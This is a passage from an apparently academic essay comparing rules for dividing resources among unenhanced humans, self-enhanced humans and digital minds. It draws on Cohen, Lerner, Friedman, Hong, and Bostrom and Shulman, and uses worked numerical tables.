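Many people might enhance themselves only because they would otherwise lose most of what they have. In the earlier example with survival costs, a human needed an efficiency of about 64 before the rule gave her enough to survive. If she raises her efficiency that far to avoid death, she chooses to do so only in a very weak sense. Cohen thinks choices can be more or less genuine, so he would have good reason to hold her less responsible than someone who was already secure and raised her efficiency to get richer.

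The case of Steve's steak supports the same conclusion. His taste did not change after he acquired it, but the price of steak did. Similarly, the human's original efficiency was enough to live on until more efficient minds arrived. If she could not have foreseen or prevented their arrival, her need to enhance is bad luck, even though the enhancement itself is a choice. A rule that ignored all chosen efficiency would place the burden of this bad luck on her, since she would pay for the treatment and accept its risks but still get nothing.

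However, her motive makes no difference to her neighbour, who drops to 33 units in the table whether the enhancer acted out of fear or ambition. The neighbour may then have to enhance herself for the same reason. This pressure excuses the people who enhance, but it doesn't give them a right to their neighbours' resources. It may give all of them a complaint against whoever adopted the rule.

It would also be hard to base the rule on motives. Cohen hinted that he would deny compensation to people who cultivate expensive tastes out of snobbery, or who gamble on being able to afford them. Knight finds this puzzling, because a snob also acts on a judgment about what is valuable. A person who enhances her hearing may love music, want a larger share of resources and fear falling behind. She may not know which of these motives moved her, and if her answer affects her income, she has an incentive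 to mention only the fear.

Someone who could catch up but refuses is in a different position. Under Cohen's 1989 view, a society that treated her ordinary human efficiency as a disadvantage could offer to pay for her enhancement. If she declined, it would owe her nothing more, unless enhancing her would cost more than supporting her as she is. She has a better case under his 2004 view. If she shares Agar's belief that the most valuable things in her life depend on her remaining human, her refusal rests on a judgment about what is worth having, and the state can't reasonably expect her to act against it. Other people would then have to support her indefinitely at a level that enhancement could have made unnecessary. Under Knight's proposal, the strength of her claim would vary with how much she would lose by changing, which only she is in a good position to know.

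## Allocation rules for cultivated capacity

A society whose members can enhance themselves can reward their new capacities with larger shares of resources, ignore those capacities, or stop basing shares on capacity altogether. The choice affects how much welfare the resources produce, how hard people compete to enhance themselves, how much an allocator must learn about each claimant, and whether unenhanced people can live on their shares.

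To compare the rules, suppose three claimants share 100 units of resources. Ann is an unenhanced human with an efficiency of 1. Beth also started at 1 but raised her own efficiency to 1,000. The third claimant is a digital mind whose makers gave it an efficiency of 1,000. Each claimant's welfare is the square root of efficiency times resources. The example leaves out survival needs and the resources used for Beth's enhancement.

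| Rule | Ann's final share | Beth's share before and after she enhances | Final total welfare | What the allocator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all capacity | 0.05 | 0.1, then 50 | 447 | everyone's present efficiency |
| Count capacity at a baseline date | 0.1 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 326 | everyone's efficiency on that date |
| Ignore chosen capacity | 0.1 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 326 | everyone's efficiency and where it came from |
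| Give everyone's preferences equal weight | 33 | 33, then 33 | 371 | how fast each claimant's returns diminish |
| Guarantee each human 10 units, then count all capacity | 10 | 10, then 45 | 427 | everyone's present efficiency and who is human |
| Divide resources equally | 33 | 33, then 33 | 371 | how many claimants there are |

Ignoring Beth's enhancement when allocating resources produces less welfare than dividing them equally, because nearly all of them go to the digital mind even though Beth could now use them just as well.

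### Counting all capacity

A welfare maximizer who could measure everything would allocate resources by people's current capacity, however they acquired it. This produces the highest total welfare in the example, but it also gives Beth the strongest incentive to enhance, since her share grows five-hundredfold. Ann loses half of her already tiny share, though she did nothing.

The closest existing practice is in health care, where services that cannot afford every treatment often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they add. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a life-saving treatment should perhaps go to a younger patient rather than an older one because she will benefit more, even though both have the same moral status. The QALY calculation does not depend on why a patient can benefit, so if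 a woman has 20 years ahead of her because she exercised, all 20 count.

Disabled people and their advocates have long objected to this method. Suppose two patients would each live another 20 years if treated, one in full health and the other with a disability that reduces the value of each year to 0.7. Saving the first adds 20 QALYs and saving the second adds 14, so the first has priority. Yet the second patient also stands to lose the rest of her life, and her existing disadvantage becomes a reason to deny her treatment. A defender could reply that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it. Sen notes that equalizing marginal utility, as the utilitarian rule requires, can similarly be seen as treating everyone's interests equally. But counting QALYs equally gives the disabled patient a smaller chance of survival, and she has good reason to want her life given equal concern instead.

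Ann's position relative to Beth resembles the disabled patient's, except that the QALY scale stops at full health, which counts as 1 however happy the patient is. An enhancement that only made Beth happier would therefore not raise her priority. But if it gave her 200 more years instead of 20, saving her would count ten times as much as saving Ann.

A health service could meet the disability objection by giving every year of life the same value when it decides whom to save. But if it used that value for all its decisions, curing a disability would seem to achieve nothing, because a year would count as 1 with or without the cure. It could avoid this problem by using one scale for saving lives and another for improving them. A society could likewise give Ann's survival as much weight as Beth's and still recognize that enhancement made Beth's life better.

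### When nobody can measure capacity

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued for equal shares while still aiming to maximize welfare. He accepted that some people may get more satisfaction from income than others, and asked how to divide income if nobody can tell who they are.

Suppose two people share 100 units, one is four times as efficient as the other, and the square-root formula applies. An allocator who knew which was which would give the efficient one 80 units, for a total welfare of 22.4. If he guesses and gets it wrong, the total is 17.9. A guess with even odds has an expected total of 20.1, while an equal split gives 21.2 for certain. Because returns diminish, a wrong guess loses more welfare, compared with an equal split, than a right guess gains. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof elegant and pointed out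 that it works even though nobody can directly compare different people's satisfactions.

The argument fails without diminishing returns. If welfare were efficiency times resources, every division would have the same expected total of 250, so giving everything to one person chosen at random would do as well as an equal split. The argument can also fail when people have survival needs, since splitting 10 units equally between two people who each need 6 would kill both. Tesfatsion extends the research that followed Lerner to people whose subsistence needs differ.

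Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, thought Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance" was loose and rebuilt the proof on five assumptions: (1) it makes sense to compare and add people's satisfactions; (2) each person's satisfaction depends only on her own income; (3) when incomes are unequal, they are statistically unrelated to people's capacity to enjoy them; (4) each additional unit of income adds less satisfaction than the last; and (5) the size of total income does not depend on how society divides it.

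Friedman then imagines sorting people into classes whose members have identical capacities, although nobody knows who belongs in which class. If income is unrelated to capacity, every class has the same average income. Within a class, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one raises total satisfaction. Incomes should therefore be equal within each class, and because the averages match, they should be equal throughout society.

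The assumption that income is unrelated to capacity is doubtful when digital minds are among the claimants. An allocator may not know which of two humans enjoys life more, but he can usually tell a human from a computer program. In the example with Ann and Beth, suppose he can identify the digital mind and knows that one of the women has reached an efficiency of 1,000, but not which one. To maximize expected welfare, he gives each woman about 17 units and the digital mind about 65. Ann gets much more than she would if he knew which woman it was. Beth gets 17 units instead of 50, so she has a strong reason to prove her efficiency.

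Friedman's main objection is that the conclusion depends on our not knowing people's capacities for satisfaction, and that we might learn them. He argues that talk of such capacities is meaningless unless someone could in principle measure them. He imagines a new technique showing that a hundred Americans are such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximizing utility would require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. He doubts that Lerner would accept that distribution. Friedman, who credits the argument to Henry Simons, concludes that equality is a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction. His example would become a practical problem if super-beneficiaries existed.

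Other critics doubt that ignorance justifies treating every possibility as equally likely. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, quotes the economist Ian Little: "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." One reply avoids probabilities by choosing the division whose worst possible result is best. This again favours equal shares, since the equal split above always yields 21.2 while the 80–20 split might yield 17.9. But Stewart considers the method extremely cautious, because it would reject an enormous gain in 99 cases out of 100 to avoid a tiny loss in the other.

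Stewart instead represents complete ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities. Equal division is then permissible under most of the decision rules he considers, but some of them also permit divisions that seem very unjust. This weakens Lerner's case for equality but does not eliminate it. Stewart also reports that Sen generalized Lerner's theorem to cover rules that give extra weight to the worse off, so a prioritarian who cannot measure capacity has the same reason to divide equally.

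Measurement would probably improve faster for digital minds than for humans. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI inspector could examine a private computer, report any crime and erase its memory of everything else. A similar inspector could verify how a digital mind works, although someone would still have to know how much welfare such a mind has. Nobody can inspect a living brain as thoroughly. Allocators might therefore give large shares to digital minds with proven capacity while treating all biological humans, enhanced or not, as average.

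### Promises to ignore enhancement

A society could try to prevent a race by fixing everyone's resource claims according to their capacities on a certain date. Beth would still have a reason to enhance herself, because her welfare would rise from 0.3 to 10 on the same small share. But enhancing would no longer let her take resources from Ann.

A welfare maximizer would find it hard to keep this promise. Before Beth enhances, ignoring later changes may be the best policy because it discourages wasteful competition. Once she has enhanced, she has already made the effort, and moving resources to her would raise total welfare from 326 to 447. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. A government that promises not to tax new factories is similarly tempted to break its promise once companies have built them. If people expect the allocator to give in, they will compete to enhance themselves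 anyway.

With faster diminishing returns, the allocator is tempted to break the promise in the other direction, by cutting Beth's share after she enhances. If η is 2 in the earlier formula where efficiency multiplies resources, a welfare-maximizing division gives Ann and Beth 49 units each before Beth enhances, but leaves Beth with only 3 afterwards because she now needs so little. She might not enhance if she expected to lose 46 units, so here a believable promise would encourage enhancement.

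An allocator who cares only about welfare will keep the promise if breaking it would cause greater losses later. That could happen if other people were still deciding whether to enhance themselves, and breaking the promise convinced them that they would gain by competing. But once everyone had reached the limits of the technology, there would be no race left to prevent, so keeping the promise would gain nothing. An allocator who thinks promises bind regardless of their consequences would not have this problem.

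Shulman and Bostrom see a related problem in their compromise between humans and super-beneficiaries. Both sides may find it attractive beforehand, but one might "trample" the other once it has the power. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives, want to preserve the arrangement and will design later generations to want the same. They are unsure whether engineering this consent is acceptable. Human cultures teach children to respect existing norms, but engineering such loyalty into eggs and sperm would be more controversial.

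Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties who don't trust each other could build one together, or the less sophisticated party could design it and the other inspect it. The second method would suit humans dealing with more capable minds, since the stronger side would have no chance to hide a trick in the design. This method fails if humans cannot build a good enough bot.

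The agreement would also have to survive frequent upheavals. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations came at their historical intervals, but measured in digital rather than human time, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. If digital minds experienced a thousand years in each calendar year, an upheaval that came once a century in their time would happen about every 37 calendar days.

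A baseline date also leaves open how to treat beings who do not exist yet. If the rule uses their capacity at creation, developers will compete to build the most efficient minds. If it treats every newcomer as average, developers gain nothing by making minds more efficient but can still gain by making more of them. A digital mind could also prove an old baseline more easily than a human could, by producing a saved copy of itself from that date.

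### Discounting chosen capacity

A rule that ignores only chosen capacity differs from a baseline rule when luck changes someone's efficiency. If an illness made a woman less efficient, she would keep her share under the baseline rule but lose part of it under the rule that ignores only chosen capacity. The discount could also be partial. If the allocator counted a tenth of the efficiency Beth had added, she would receive about 9 units instead of 0.1 or 50, and keep some incentive to compete. The allocator would have to know how each claimant acquired each capacity, and people could still escape the discount by having someone else enhance them, as with the sister whose parents enhanced her as an embryo.

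Such a rule treats beings differently because of their history. This seems to conflict with the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which Shulman and Bostrom take from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Under that principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

For example, an upload might remember choosing her capacities, while a digital mind has the same capacities and identical but false memories that its makers gave it. The two could function the same way and have the same experiences, yet a rule that ignores chosen capacity would give the digital mind far more resources.

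Discounting cultivated capacity does not violate the ontogeny principle as written, because the principle concerns moral status and not the size of a claim. Bostrom and Shulman say that beings of equal status need not receive the same treatment in every respect. In one of their examples, copies made by illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to reduce the incentive to create them. A discount would similarly reduce the incentive to cultivate capacity, and it could be fairer, since Beth chose her enhancement and the copies did not choose to exist.

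The principle is also about how beings came into existence, and Beth existed before she enhanced herself. Read strictly, it covers her sister, who was enhanced as an embryo, but not Beth, who chose treatment at 30. This is a weak defence of the discount. If a being's origin doesn't affect its moral status, it is hard to see why a later event should when the resulting mind is the same.

Kagan's view that status acts as a weight on interests poses a stronger challenge. If an allocator divides Beth's expected gain by a thousand because of how she became able to enjoy it, he gives her interest less weight than an equally strong interest of the digital mind's. This looks very much like giving her a lower status, but whether it is depends on how far the discount extends. A state that reduces her claim to income still treats her as an equal if it would spend as much to spare her an hour of pain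 as it would for anyone else, but not if it discounts her pain too.

Under the substrate principle, a state could give a biological woman more than an upload with the same mind because her body costs more to maintain, but it would need some other reason if the costs were equal. Bostrom and Shulman mention one possible exception, from Mary Anne Warren, who argued that ties to beings of higher status can raise a being's status above what its capacities alone would give it, as with pets and babies. Unenhanced humans might gain some protection from their ties to enhanced friends and relatives, but people without such ties would not.

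### Equal weight for everyone's preferences

An allocator could give everyone's preferences equal weight to avoid comparing how strongly different beings feel. The allocator would have to impose a common scale on those preferences, because choices alone do not reveal one.

A simple method scores every being's best possible outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead that the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say" is to adjust their scores to have the same variance, a measure of spread around the average. Both methods erase the difference between Ann, Beth and the digital mind. Beth's welfare is always about 32 times what Ann's would be on the same resources, but rescaling removes this factor, so all three receive a third.

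Beth could still increase her share by changing how quickly her returns diminish. Suppose she stops getting bored, so that her welfare rises in direct proportion to her resources while Ann's still rises with the square root. If they divide all the resources between them, scoring each person's outcomes from 0 to 1 gives Beth 75% and Ann 25%. Equalizing the variance of their welfare scores, with every possible division counted equally, gives Beth 62.5% and Ann 37.5%. Under either method, a human whose enjoyment levels off early would receive a small share when competing with minds whose enjoyment keeps rising with resources.

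Claimants could also lie about their preferences. If scores run from 0 to 1, someone who rates three outcomes at 1, 0.6 and 0 might report the middle one as 0 to improve her chance of getting her favourite. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no method of this general kind is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and does not let one party dictate the result. If an allocator could detect lies, a claimant might instead change herself so that she really cares only about her favourite.

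In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that when people are unsure which moral theory is true, using equal variance to weigh the theories can lead them to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory they take seriously. If this problem carries over from theories to persons, a state could make a series of divisions that everyone had reason to regret.

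Shulman and Bostrom add that equal weight may not be an acceptable basis for cooperation, because powerful parties with good alternatives would count no more than weak ones and might refuse to take part. Equal weight is attractive for unenhanced humans as long as the powerful do take part. But a digital mind that made a million copies of itself would have a million times as much say, because each copy would count equally.

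### Priority for worse-off groups

Hong's group prioritarianism avoids this problem by giving priority to groups instead of individuals. He motivates it with a choice between protecting a habitat where 100 polar bears can each enjoy 5 units of welfare a year, and replacing it with a mall that gives 1,000 humans one extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would save the bears. Hong thinks a view on which only welfare matters can explain this judgment if it gives more weight to gains for groups with less welfare overall.

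If humans receive a share *x* of all resources and super-beneficiaries receive *y*, the value of the outcome is

*g*(*w*ₕ(*x*)) + *g*(*w*ₛ(*y*)),

where *w*ₕ and *w*ₛ give the total welfare of each group and *g* is a concave function, meaning one that rises more slowly as welfare increases. Hong assumes that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources, so *w*ₕ(*x*) = *x* and *w*ₛ(*y*) = 1,000*y*. The best division then depends on how strongly *g* curves. Hong gives the results for the square root and the logarithm. The function −1/*w*, which curves more strongly still, shows how the human share keeps growing.

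| Function *g* | Human share if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |
| −1/*w* | 97% | 99% |

When *g* is the square root, taking resources from humans makes the outcome worse once their share falls below 0.1%, so replacing the last humans is no longer an improvement. When *g* is the logarithm, each group gets half, regardless of their efficiencies. Because *g* applies to a group's total, a group gains nothing by having more members of the same efficiency, so a trillion digital minds together get no more than a million would. Individual prioritarianism does not guarantee this.

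But a society could also increase total value by splitting a group. Hong imagines oppressing bald people slightly so that they become a separate group. On the square-root function, a single group with 1,000 units of welfare has a value of 31.6, while two groups, one with 500 units and one with just under 500, have a combined value of almost 44.7. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong says that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable. He admits that this principle has unwelcome results, since it also means that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse. The principle also makes a world with only humans incomparable to one with both humans and super-beneficiaries.

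Hong does not say which group an enhanced human belongs to, but the outcome depends heavily on this. Suppose there are 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries, the logarithm applies, and each group divides its resources equally among its members. One woman then becomes as efficient as the super-beneficiaries. The table shows welfare as a multiple of each human's starting welfare.

| How the state classifies the enhanced woman | Her share of all resources | Her welfare | Welfare of each other human |
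|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Super-beneficiary | 0.05% | 100 | 1.01 |
| A new group of one | 33% | 66,667 | 0.67 |

If she joins the super-beneficiaries, the remaining humans each gain slightly, because they split the same half of all resources among one fewer person. If 99 of the 100 left, the last human would receive half of everything. She would rather remain in the human group, and would do best by persuading the state that she belonged to a group of her own, so the race would be partly about how people are classified.

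These figures assume equal division within groups, which Hong's formula does not require. For simplicity, he adds up welfare within each group. If the allocator divides the human half to maximize that sum, the enhanced woman receives all of it when she counts as human, and the other 99 people receive nothing. They would then need her to leave the group, unless it had its own rule to protect less efficient members.

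Hong suggests that a group matters morally when its defining feature helps explain a vast difference in well-being. He uses this idea to separate humans from super-beneficiaries. By the same test, enhanced humans would leave the human group and might join the digital minds whose efficiency they shared. He also says that nobody can work out which groups matter without relying on their judgments about fair division. Relying on those judgments is a reasonable way to reject absurd groups, but it means the theory can do little to settle disagreements about whether an enhanced woman's share is fair.

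Hong allows past welfare to count toward a group's total because he wants to explain why people owe reparations to groups that once suffered oppression. Humans would do much worse under this approach than if only present welfare counted, since they have existed for a long time and the first super-beneficiaries would have no past. If humans' past welfare equalled what they could now get from all available resources, the logarithmic rule would allocate everything to super-beneficiaries until they caught up.

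Hong also considers a small group of royals with wonderful lives and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. The larger group may have more total welfare because of its size, so his view could favour creating one more royal with an acceptable life over doubling the well-being of everyone in the larger group. He suggests measuring a group's welfare in a way that depends less on its size, or accepting this result for the sake of human survival. The same flaw would benefit a human group reduced to a few rich holdouts.

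### Limits on copying

Most rules that give each being a share can be exploited by making copies of oneself. Shulman and Bostrom suggest three kinds of legal limit, and think people would accept each of them for humans if humans could reproduce as quickly as software. A state could require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, issue permits to reproduce under a quota, or require a person who duplicates herself to share her voting power with her copies.

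In the basic-income example, a digital mind needs 0.05 units a year to live and a human needs 6. A bond earning 5% a year would have to be 1 unit for the digital mind and 120 units for the human to cover these needs. The bond protects the public budget from insolvency, but digital minds would still be much easier to create than humans. The bond also covers only what a new mind needs. A super-beneficiary whose creator had paid for its upkeep would still gain enormously from further resources, so a welfare maximizer would give it those resources.

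A quota can stop population growth entirely, but somebody has to decide who gets the permits. Sharing votes removes the political reward for copying, since a woman and her nine copies would each have a tenth of a vote. The state could divide claims to resources in the same way. In the earlier copying example, nine copies raised one claimant's combined share from 50 units to 91. If she had to split her original claim with her copies, each of the ten would have 5 units, their combined share would stay at 50, and her neighbour would lose nothing.

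The copies might then have too little to live on, through no choice of their own. Combining a shared claim with a bond would prevent this, because nobody could create a copy without first setting aside enough for it. The same idea could apply to enhancement. When one of two equal neighbours doubles her efficiency under proportional shares, she takes about 17 units from the other. If the state made her return them, both would have 50, as they would under equal shares.

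### Guaranteed and equal shares

A guaranteed minimum protects unenhanced people without removing all rewards for efficiency. If Ann is guaranteed 10 units, total welfare is 427 instead of the maximum of 447, a loss of about 4%. If returns did not diminish, the same guarantee would reduce total welfare by almost 10%.

A guaranteed share also weakens the incentive to race. Suppose a human is guaranteed 10% of the resources she shares with a digital mind whose efficiency is 1,000. Under the square-root rule, she gets no more than 10% until her own efficiency exceeds 111. Until then, enhancement benefits her only by letting her live better on the resources she already has. Above 111, further enhancement also lets her take resources from the digital mind.

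Shulman and Bostrom defend preserving human property and privileges as a practical compromise, whether or not it is ideal in moral theory. They compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, "such as the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". People support all of these without first asking who would get the most welfare from the money. Like these minorities, humans would depend on others' willingness to keep paying.

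An allocator could cap what any individual receives without deciding who is human. If nobody could have more than 40 units, Beth and the digital mind would get 40 each and Ann would get 20, for a total welfare of 404. But limits on copying would be even more necessary with a cap than with a guarantee. If the digital mind made one copy of itself, the three efficient claimants would get about 33 units each, all below the cap, and Ann would get 0.03.

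Dividing resources equally would give Ann 33 units and remove the reward for appearing more efficient than anyone else. Beth would fund her enhancement from her own 33 units. Even if it used 10 of them, her welfare would rise from 6 to 153, so she would have a strong reason to do it. She would also bear the loss if it failed. The allocator would not need to know whether she had enhanced herself or how happy she was.

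Before subtracting the cost of enhancement, equal shares produce 17% less total welfare than counting all capacity, and without diminishing returns they would produce a third less. Someone who thinks Ann has as much right to resources as anyone else may accept this loss, but a welfare maximizer who can measure capacity will not. He could still hope that Ann would give some of her share away.

Equal shares would not protect Ann for long if every new digital mind could claim one, as the basic-income example showed. The state could instead divide resources equally once and then require anyone who creates a mind to provide for it from their own share, so that existing people would keep what they had however many minds others created.

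Later generations would no longer start out equal, since rich creators could give their new minds more than poor creators could. Some people would also be unable to afford enhancement. Friedman suggested that social investment in training and taxes on inheritance might interfere less with the efficient use of resources than direct redistribution of income. A state could apply his suggestion by taxing large gifts to new minds and spending the money on enhancement for people who wanted it but could not afford it.
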